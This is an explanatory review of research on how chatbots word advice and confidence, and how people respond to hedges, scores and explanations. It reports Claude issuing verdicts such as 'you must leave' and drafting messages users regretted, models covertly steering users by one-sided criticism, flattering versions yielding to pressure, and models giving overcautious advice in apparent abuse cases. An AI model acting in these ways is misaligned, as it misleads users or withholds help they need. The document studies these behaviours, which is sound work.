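*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for more forceful behaviour in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Claude models screened the conversations and rated them from none to severe on three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand moral judgments to Claude, or let it make decisions that should reflect the user's own values. An automated tool grouped and summarised the conversations so that no researcher had to read private messages.

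In the worst conversations, Claude's answers resembled the persuasive boiler answer, but they were about people. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", assigned blame in percentages and told users "you must leave" or "block them". It also wrote complete messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait first. Some users treated Claude as an authority, saying things like "you know better than me", and a few called it "Master".

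Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe risk at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for decisions. Users treated Claude as an authority to a severe degree in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Mild cases of the three risks were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Rates again varied widely by subject, with a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software.

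These rates don't measure how often Claude gives confident verdicts. The scale for moral judgments depends largely on how much the user leaves those judgments to Claude, so a harsh verdict on someone's husband could count as mild if the user asked for it only once. Small classifier errors could also distort the lowest rates. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but if it wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 10,000 as severe, more than half of the conversations marked severe for decisions would be mistakes.

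Users usually invited this behaviour. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", often over dozens of exchanges, and seldom objected to the answers. Anthropic stresses in its summary that Claude wasn't pushing people in a direction of its own. That is a fair defence against manipulation, but users who ask for advice about a quarrel with their partner haven't asked Claude to be certain about the partner when it has heard only one side.

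Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in fewer cases. In 0.018% of conversations, about 270 in this sample, users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and most of them expressed no regret. Both rates probably understate the harm, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice has little reason to go back and tell it.

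The risk seems to have grown. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe risk rose throughout, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within high-risk subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole increase. The increase began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also have fewer other things to complain about as models make fewer basic mistakes.

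### Advice that holds back

General chatbots rarely try to complete a sale, according to Tannenbaum (2026) in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*. He searched the first replies in 279 conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which people asked GPT models for help choosing or buying something. Phrases such as "recommend" or "best option" appeared in 22.6% of replies, and qualifications such as "it depends" appeared in 39.1%. None contained a phrase from his list of sales steps, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In a stricter sample of 56 people who clearly wanted to buy, 42.9% of replies contained a recommendation and 57.1% a qualification. None of these contained a sales step either.

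Newer models also rarely used sales language unless the user mentioned a purchase. GPT-5.4 used none of the listed sales phrases in response to 221 prompts that asked for a recommendation. The average rate was 9.5% across 42 prompts that mentioned buying, booking or ordering. The prompts came from companies tracking how chatbots talk about their brands, so they aren't a sample of ordinary shoppers' questions.

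Word lists are a crude way to measure persuasion. Both of the invented boiler answers recommend replacement, and one is full of doubt, yet neither contains any of the phrases that Tannenbaum gives as examples of recommendations or qualifications. A chatbot can also argue hard for one laptop without offering to order it. Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to Javo, a specialised sales agent, and so has an interest in showing that ordinary chatbots sell badly. His figures are reasonable evidence that chatbots don't try to close sales, but weak evidence about how one-sided their advice is.

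He also gave GPT-5-nano five invented shopping problems, once as a general assistant and once as a sales representative. All five sales replies included a concrete next step, compared with two of the general assistant's, but only three replies in each role clearly chose the right product. When one buyer said they might outgrow an office after six months, the sales version recommended a 24-month contract because the rent was lower. The general assistant gave the same buyer an indecisive answer, which was less useful than good advice but safer than recommending the long contract. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

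Relationship advice provides stronger evidence that chatbots are cautious. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' answers with the top-voted Reddit reply to each of 11,565 posts. On a measure of confident wording relative to hedging, the Reddit replies scored 0.42 and the models scored between 0.15 and 0.28. On a similar measure of advice to leave the partner, the Reddit replies scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. One woman wrote that her partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top reply called it "textbook abuse" and told her to leave, while a model asked if she had tried talking openly about her feelings.

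The gap was widest where Reddit users agreed most. In 153 threads where at least 70% of replies used the language of leaving, the top replies scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57. Part of this gap arises because van Nuenen picked these threads for their advice to leave. Reddit's voting also rewards blunt replies, so friends or counsellors would probably sound more like the models than these commenters. He also chose cost-efficient models over the most capable ones. Even so, the models recognised many of the same warning signs but held back, which could be dangerous in a case of abuse.

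How hesitant a chatbot sounds may also depend on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same mental health cases, described by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Many models answered the clinician as a colleague would and gave the others hedged, simplified advice.

Van Nuenen's findings seem to contradict those of Sharma and colleagues, who found Claude telling users that they must leave. But van Nuenen's models each wrote one reply to one post, whereas in the worst Claude conversations users kept asking for a verdict, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges. A chatbot that starts out cautious may become much firmer as the user keeps asking.

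### Steering without saying so

Advice can be one-sided even when its wording is hedged. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 220 questions without a correct answer, from whether to cancel student debt to whether it's acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands. They first identified each model's preferred side by making it choose between two opposing answers. Then, in new conversations, a user leaned towards one side and asked for help thinking the question through.

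Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's preferred side, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. 85% of the critical replies presented no view as the model's own. Two other language models judged the replies, so these percentages are approximate, but the difference is large. Although users can generally see that a reply disagrees with them, they can't easily see that a model with the opposite preference would have supported them.

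The six models behaved very differently on public policy. Grok 4.6 tended to push its preferred side, while GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly went along with the user. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. When Pradhan and colleagues asked the models to argue for one side, all six could argue either side at nearly full strength. The differences in their advice must therefore come from their default behaviour, which developers shape in training, deliberately or not.

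### Why training may favour decisive answers

Developers typically train a model first on a huge body of text, then on example answers, and then with feedback on its own answers. Much of the feedback has come from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. Because people can't rate millions of answers, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so any bias in the scores can shape how it writes.

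Both raters and reward models penalise doubt. In sets of human comparisons, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found hedging in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in the rejected answers, so raters didn't favour extra confidence either. The reward model in the same study gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82. Hedged statements scored below zero, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes. In the boiler example, training on these judgements would favour "Replace it" over "I'd lean towards replacing it", but it wouldn't favour adding "This is clearly the right decision".

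The bias against hedged answers persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. A wrong answer that opens this way ought to score higher than the same answer stated flatly, because it warns the reader. All five models scored the flat version higher. Adding the phrase to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues were able to reduce the bias by removing a component that tracks hedging from the models' internal calculations.

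Training on questions with checkable answers creates a separate incentive. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "I don't know" also earns 0. Guessing costs nothing, so a model learns always to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes subtracting a penalty λ for each wrong answer and leaving "I don't know" at zero. A model with probability p of being right then earns on average

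p − λ(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, answering pays only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 100, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, the threshold is 99%. The usual reward sets λ at zero, and then even a 1% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

Neither incentive applies directly to advice about boilers or marriages, which has no set correct answer, but behavior learned in one kind of training can carry over to other situations. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that models trained on examples of persuasion about harmless topics became more likely to write persuasively about controversial and harmful ones without being asked.

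Other parts of training seem to have the opposite effect. Van Nuenen suggests that safety training is one plausible reason chatbots give cautious relationship advice. When he told the models to answer as a Reddit commenter would, the gap in hedging shrank by 48%, so at least some of them could be blunter than they were by default. The likely result is a chatbot that states facts flatly but gives cautious advice on subjects its developer considers sensitive, which probably don't include boilers.

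### Do users approve of decisive answers?

Developers who train on users' ratings will get more of whatever users like. Claude users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations that Sharma and colleagues considered risky, but fewer than average when they had apparently acted on the advice and regretted it. Users who rate a conversation immediately can't account for regret they feel a week later. In a separate test with 360 invented prompts, however, one of Anthropic's reward models neither favoured nor discouraged risky replies much.

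*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared accuracy with approval in four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two flattering versions were instructed to agree with the user to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test, at 53% to 54%. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the baseline on 59.6% and the most flattering version on 8.7%.

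Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated it out of five. The objective version scored lower than the baseline on both satisfaction (3.76 compared with 4.41) and trust (3.73 compared with 4.26). Extra flattery did not raise ratings above the baseline's, perhaps because the baseline was already very agreeable. People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions. In a second experiment, 198 people improved their emails about equally with each version's feedback. High ratings were therefore a poor guide to both accuracy and usefulness, although Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on different tasks from the ones people rated.

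This experiment was designed to test agreement, but people in it also gave lower ratings to the more direct assistant. On a set of test prompts, 81% of the baseline's replies were "indirect", compared with 54% of the objective version's. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses an adapted form of this measure, which counts a reply as indirect if it offers a suggestion such as "you could" instead of a verdict or an order. The objective version probably got lower ratings because it also disagreed with people more. A homeowner who already wants a new boiler, for example, may well prefer a gentle reply that supports the purchase over a firm one that recommends repair.

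## Does confident wording make people believe an answer?

Confident wording makes people more likely to believe an answer, at least when they have little else to judge it by. It raises belief in wrong answers as well as right ones. A chatbot would therefore help its users if it sounded sure only when it was likely to be right, but current models' wording is a poor match for their own confidence.

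Steyvers and colleagues, who introduced the calibration and discrimination gaps, measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches its readers. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced with much stronger models. The exact sizes of the gaps are therefore out of date, but people's reactions to "I am sure" have probably changed less.

### How much doubt reaches the reader

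A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Steyvers and colleagues used these probabilities to measure models' confidence in their answers. For 350 multiple-choice questions per model, they took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the figure for the letter the model chose. For 336 trivia questions, they showed GPT-4o mini its own short answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

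In the first experiment, 122 people each used the model's ordinary explanations to estimate how likely each of 40 answers was to be right. The table compares their estimates with the model's confidence. The "matched wording" rows come from a second experiment, described below.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
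| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

When readers saw ordinary explanations, their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones was not far above chance, with an AUC of about 0.6 for every model. The calibration gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and small for GPT-4o mini. Readers mostly overestimated the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not detectably better at judging the answers.

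Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made them harder than usual. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its selected questions correctly, compared with 63% of the full set. But a reader who expected 63% would have been only eight points too confident, so the selection explains little of readers' overconfidence.

The models wrote each explanation after choosing the answer. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that after giving an answer, a model produces whatever text best fits it. A low-confidence answer would then get as assertive an explanation as a high-confidence one.

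### Changing the wording and the length

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in which a model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. Readers' confidence rose with each increase in stated certainty, for all three models. The data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording affected their confidence than if it didn't.

Readers also believed GPT-3.5's long explanations (a median of 115 words) more than its short ones (34 words), and believed both more than responses of about nine words that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. But long explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones; the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Readers seem to have treated length as a sign of quality, as the peripheral route would predict. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, though,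 so this comparison can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of length.

Steyvers and colleagues got doubtful explanations by instructing the model to explain why it was not sure, and these often included arguments against the model's own answer. One doubtful explanation of a physics problem ended by naming a different option as correct. This was a flaw because readers may have reacted to these arguments as well as to the words "not sure". A follow-up with 81 people reduced the problem by having the model rewrite its ordinary explanation in a more or less confident tone, and the results were similar.

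*Relying on the Unreliable* compared many phrases in a simulated trivia task. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I would answer it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Most of the increase came from removing the doubt, and the rest came from adding emphasis. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, such as 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure".

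### Matching the words to the model's confidence

If people respond to "not sure", a chatbot could use the phrase for its weakest answers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with the ratings they already had. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" answers only if the model's confidence was 65% or less, "sure" answers only if it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" answers only if it was in between. They recalculated the readers' scores from the remaining ratings.

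Matched wording closed between about a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap, depending on the model. Readers' calibration also improved, and for GPT-4o mini it became better than the model's own, which was possible because that model tended to be underconfident. These results somewhat overstate the benefit, since the researchers picked the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, readers' AUC averaged 0.649 over all the cut-offs tried, still better than the 0.589 with ordinary explanations.

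Every participant saw confident and doubtful phrases attached to answers without regard to the model's confidence, so none had reason to learn that "not sure" meant anything. Someone who spent months using a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence might pay more attention to its doubtful phrases.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make people's own answers more accurate, because they rarely knew better than the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

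### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on hedging, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers in July 2023 from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, an earlier-generation chatbot, and four of the eight were wrong.

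One group saw the answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
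|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", significantly reduced people's agreement with the system's answers and increased their accuracy, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear", had smaller effects in the same directions, which could have been due to chance. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, the only significant difference was in how willing people were to use the system, so the results don't establish that first-person hedges work better.

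First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") and impersonal ones ("it's not clear") may also work differently. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a significant drop. The drop in the first-person group, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was smaller and not significant, but that group was also warier of unhedged answers. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the first-person group got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. One possible reason is that people take "I'm not sure" as an admission about the system and "it's not clear" as a comment on the question. About 21% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations for its uncertainty, compared with 7% of the impersonal group.

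Randomly placed hedges made people more accurate by making them more cautious, which helps when half of the answers are wrong. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, hedges made people less willing to accept an answer (the criterion moved from about −1.04 to −0.50) but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 1.18 to 0.91).

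The same hedges would make people less accurate if the chatbot were right more often. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. Counting only these effects, hedging answers at random lowers accuracy once the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the break-even point is about 74%. Many chatbots are right more often than that on everyday questions, so hedges need to appear mainly on wrong answers to help.

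Microsoft uses these first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

### Scores and highlights

Later work supports the warning. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions of the same kind, with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Three of the four groups saw uncertainty scores instead of verbal hedges. One group saw a score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and the third saw each word highlighted in red, with a darker shade where the model was more uncertain.

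None of the displays made people more accurate. Highlighting words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% with no display to 73.0%, perhaps because the words without a highlight looked as though someone had checked them. Showing scores for each reasoning step didn't change agreement, but it seems to have replaced some of the checking it was meant to encourage. People who saw these scores clicked links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display. They also searched the web less often and were less sure of their own answers.

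The scores were often poor because the researchers deliberately kept cases in which the model was overconfident about a wrong answer. Each display also used a different method to calculate uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the level of detail, the design and the numbers. It does show that adding a sign of doubt to an answer can make people more inclined to accept it.

### Does current models' wording track their accuracy?

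Hedges help only if a model uses a phrase such as "probably" at roughly the same level of confidence each time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers contradicted each sentence of the original. A sentence that none of them contradicted got a confidence of 1. They defined what "probably" means for a model on a set of questions as the average confidence of all its sentences containing the word.

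The confidence behind the same hedge varied with the subject. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a hedge on one set of questions predicted the confidence of new sentences with an error of 0.11 on the same set and 0.26 on a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were lower, at 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because its confidence barely differed from one hedge to another. If "possibly" and "almost certainly" both go with a confidence of about 0.9, the confidence is easy to predict, but readers can't learn from the choice of hedge how confident the model is.

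Whether a model hedges may be more informative than which hedge it picks. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but Liu and Cohan counted having no hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. They also told the models to hedge when uncertain, which ordinary users rarely do. They measured confidence by how consistent a model's answers were, so a model that makes the same mistake every time counts as fully confident.

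A model could fail this test because it has a poor estimate of its own confidence or because it chooses the wrong words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, isolated the choice of words by giving nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated forecasts with known probabilities. The models picked from seven labels, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They generally gave the same forecast the same label each time, but the labels didn't reliably follow the order of the probabilities. The models were worse at describing how certain a forecast was than at describing how likely the event was. Giving them the exact figures didn't solve the problem, so at least part of it comes from turning numbers into words. Most of the nine models were small, and the largest ones may do better than the overall result suggests.

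Readers also disagree about what hedges mean, with large differences between languages. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of certainty in seven languages. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest probability that each answer seemed to express. The average range was 39% to 61% in English and 47% to 69% in Italian. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest phrases higher probabilities than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave the strongest phrases lower ones. Some of these differences may come from the phrases used, which native speakers had not checked in every language. Each language also had only seven to ten raters.

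Terranova and colleagues then compared readers' interpretations with the accuracy of 23 open models. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities were the best guide to accuracy, followed by the consistency of repeated answers and then by hedges. Percentages the models wrote out, such as "73%", were the worst. In a smaller test without answer options, hedges had a calibration error of 0.49. English was the best-calibrated language overall, although its lead over French was not significant. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest commercial chatbots.

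Even perfect wording couldn't make up for errors in a model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. If a chatbot hedged the doubtful answers instead, it would be telling users to doubt many correct answers.

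### When people resist a confident answer

The people in these experiments mostly faced questions they couldn't answer without help. Confidence may work differently when people trust their own judgment. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and missed deadlines were true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, and both the detector and the participants used a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The detector was right 54% of the time for half the participants and 89% of the time for the other half.

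When the detector classified an account as a lie, people's ratings were on average 19.4 points closer to "true" than the detector's, but when it classified an account as true, their ratings were only 5.3 points closer to "lie". For accounts classified as lies, this gap grew as the detector's confidence rose. Loconte and colleagues had predicted the opposite for the accurate detector.

Part of this growth is arithmetic. Someone who ignored the detector and always answered +10 would be 15 points from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 55 points from a confident one at −45. The greater distance therefore doesn't prove that confident accusations persuaded people less than hesitant ones. They may even have moved people further. But arithmetic can't easily explain why people treated accusations and reassurances so differently. When the detector's verdict was "true", how far people's answers were from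 it did not change significantly with the detector's confidence, so people seem to have followed the verdict even when its stated confidence was high.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people resisted the detector's accusations because they tend to assume that others are honest and dislike accusing them, and because they overrate their own ability to spot lies. Those who thought they were better than the detector departed further from its judgments (a correlation of 0.34). The detector's record mattered only at the highest level of confidence, where people departed further from the detector that was 54% accurate than from the one that was 89% accurate. Sounding very sure seems to reduce the influence of a source that people know is often wrong.

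People would have done better if the accurate detector had persuaded them more. With its help, they had an AUC of 0.76 for telling true accounts from false ones, while the detector alone had 0.90. With the poor detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector alone 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. However, participants had nothing at stake in their answers, and the detector showed its confidence on a slider. People might react differently to a chatbot that wrote "this person is clearly lying".

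Confidence is therefore likely to persuade most when people can't judge the matter themselves and don't know how often the source is wrong. The homeowner with the broken boiler is in this position, and has no particular reason to resist being told to replace it. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users seldom objected even to verdicts on people they knew far better than the chatbot did, such as being told that their husband is a narcissist. This may be because they had asked for a verdict and already half believed it.

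## Do the reasons given lead people to follow wrong answers?

People are more likely to accept a chatbot's answer when it comes with reasons, whether the answer is right or wrong. In several experiments, reasons increased acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones, so users were no less accurate overall and sometimes more accurate. Reasons seem to help people catch mistakes mainly when the reasons are easy to check.

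In principle, a reason should make a mistake easier to find because it gives people something to check. If a chatbot says a heating system needs replacing because the heat exchanger has cracked, an engineer can inspect the heat exchanger. But a language model can also write fluent reasons for a wrong answer. For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT explain why the correct answer to a question was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. When the responses had no links to sources, explained right answers averaged 5.52 and explained wrong ones 5.51.

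*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early study, tested AI advice on 1,626 people. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall they did not detectably improve accuracy beyond showing only the AI's answer and its confidence score.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A team including Kim and Liao, who had also worked on the hedging experiment, repeated the test with a chatbot's prose. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some responses contained only an answer, while others added a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, or both. Participants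 could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination (d′) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

The last two rows come from applying the signal detection formulas to the acceptance rates. Discrimination is negative in the first two columns because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers usually looked more plausible than the right ones.

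Explanations mostly lowered the criterion, meaning that people became more willing to accept any answer. The small improvement in discrimination with explanations is within sampling error. Sources improved discrimination by about half a point and barely changed the criterion. Some participants evidently compared Theta's answers with its sources, since 45 wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its sources contradicted it.

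However, most participants (189 of 308) opened no links. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% if they had not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be due to the kind of person who checks.

Explanations increased overreliance, but they also raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%, because accuracy rose 11.0 points when the chatbot was right and fell only 4.6 points when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations would improve users' accuracy with any chatbot that was right more than about 30% of the time. This estimate probably overstates how much explanations help. The right answers were often surprising, and people rejected a third of them when they came without reasons, so explanations had more room to help than they would with plausible right answers.

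Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contained contradictions. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Readers therefore respond to flaws in the reasons, but they still accepted most of the answers that the explanations themselves undermined. The study had only three such questions and did not assign contradictions randomly, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap.

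Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Participants wrote one for 65.3% of wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, and for 27.6% of those with an explanation. The drop for right answers was about the same size. People have less reason to ask when their question has already been answered, but asking less also gives them fewer chances to discover that advice is wrong.

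### Reasons written to persuade

Theta's explanations were ordinary ChatGPT prose. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether a deliberately persuasive style has a larger effect. GPT-4o read short profiles and predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. It was right about two-thirds of the time for students and about three-quarters for incomes. The 320 participants each judged 20 profiles. They saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

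Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and judge less accurately, but neither happened. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, people followed the AI significantly more often only when the explanation was neutral. The increase was borderline for the mildly persuasive version, and reliance tapered off with the extreme version, whose exaggerated and sometimes manipulative language may have put people off. The extreme version also slowed people down, even though the timer started only once the whole explanation had appeared.

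Following a fairly accurate AI more often didn't improve participants' accuracy. When Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and explanations appeared to weaken this tendency. The researchers ran this analysis after the planned tests, so its results are tentative and need further study. The share of participants who were more accurate than the AI was 30.0% with the prediction alone, 31.2% with neutral explanations and 22.5% to 23.8% with persuasive ones, but these differences are also tentative and could easily be due to chance.

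### When reasons made people more accurate

Another 2026 experiment, by Cohen and colleagues, had a much more favourable result. Eighty science and engineering students saw ChatGPT-5's answers to law school admission test (LSAT) questions, and 60% of the answers were right. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw ChatGPT's explanation, an explanation written by experts, or the probability that ChatGPT gave for each option.

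| Shown with ChatGPT's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points. About 16 of those points came from following more right answers and eight from correcting more wrong ones. The group given explanations was the only one that did better than ChatGPT alone, but it still left more than half of ChatGPT's mistakes uncorrected.

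The gain in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence on error correction is weaker. Each group had 20 people with four wrong answers each, so the comparison is between 38 corrections out of 80 and 22 out of 80. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

The result is surprising because Bansal and colleagues had also used LSAT questions, with an AI that was right 65% of the time, and found that expert explanations gave no significant benefit over a confidence score. Cohen and colleagues reused those expert explanations in their own experiment and found them much less useful than ChatGPT's.

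Much of the difference may come from how the two sets of explanations were written. For the expert explanations, Bansal and colleagues condensed a preparation book's explanations of the right answers, then wrote an argument for each wrong option in the same style. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two on each of the four options, describing what the option stated and how it related to the argument. They showed the results unedited, so participants could probably compare ChatGPT's comments on the chosen option with its comments on the others. If so, part of the benefit came from seeing the alternatives discussed, and persuasive answers tend to leave that discussion out.

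### Can the reader check the reasons?

The kind of question also differs. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is in the text, so if an explanation claims that an option contradicts the author's argument, a careful reader can check. A student's profile doesn't settle whether the student passed. One profile described a 17-year-old who studied for five to ten hours a week, had never failed a class and wanted to go to university. An explanation could cite all of this accurately in support of a wrong prediction, and checking the details wouldn't reveal the error.

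This suggests that reasons help when users can test them against the question itself. Some of the evidence fits:

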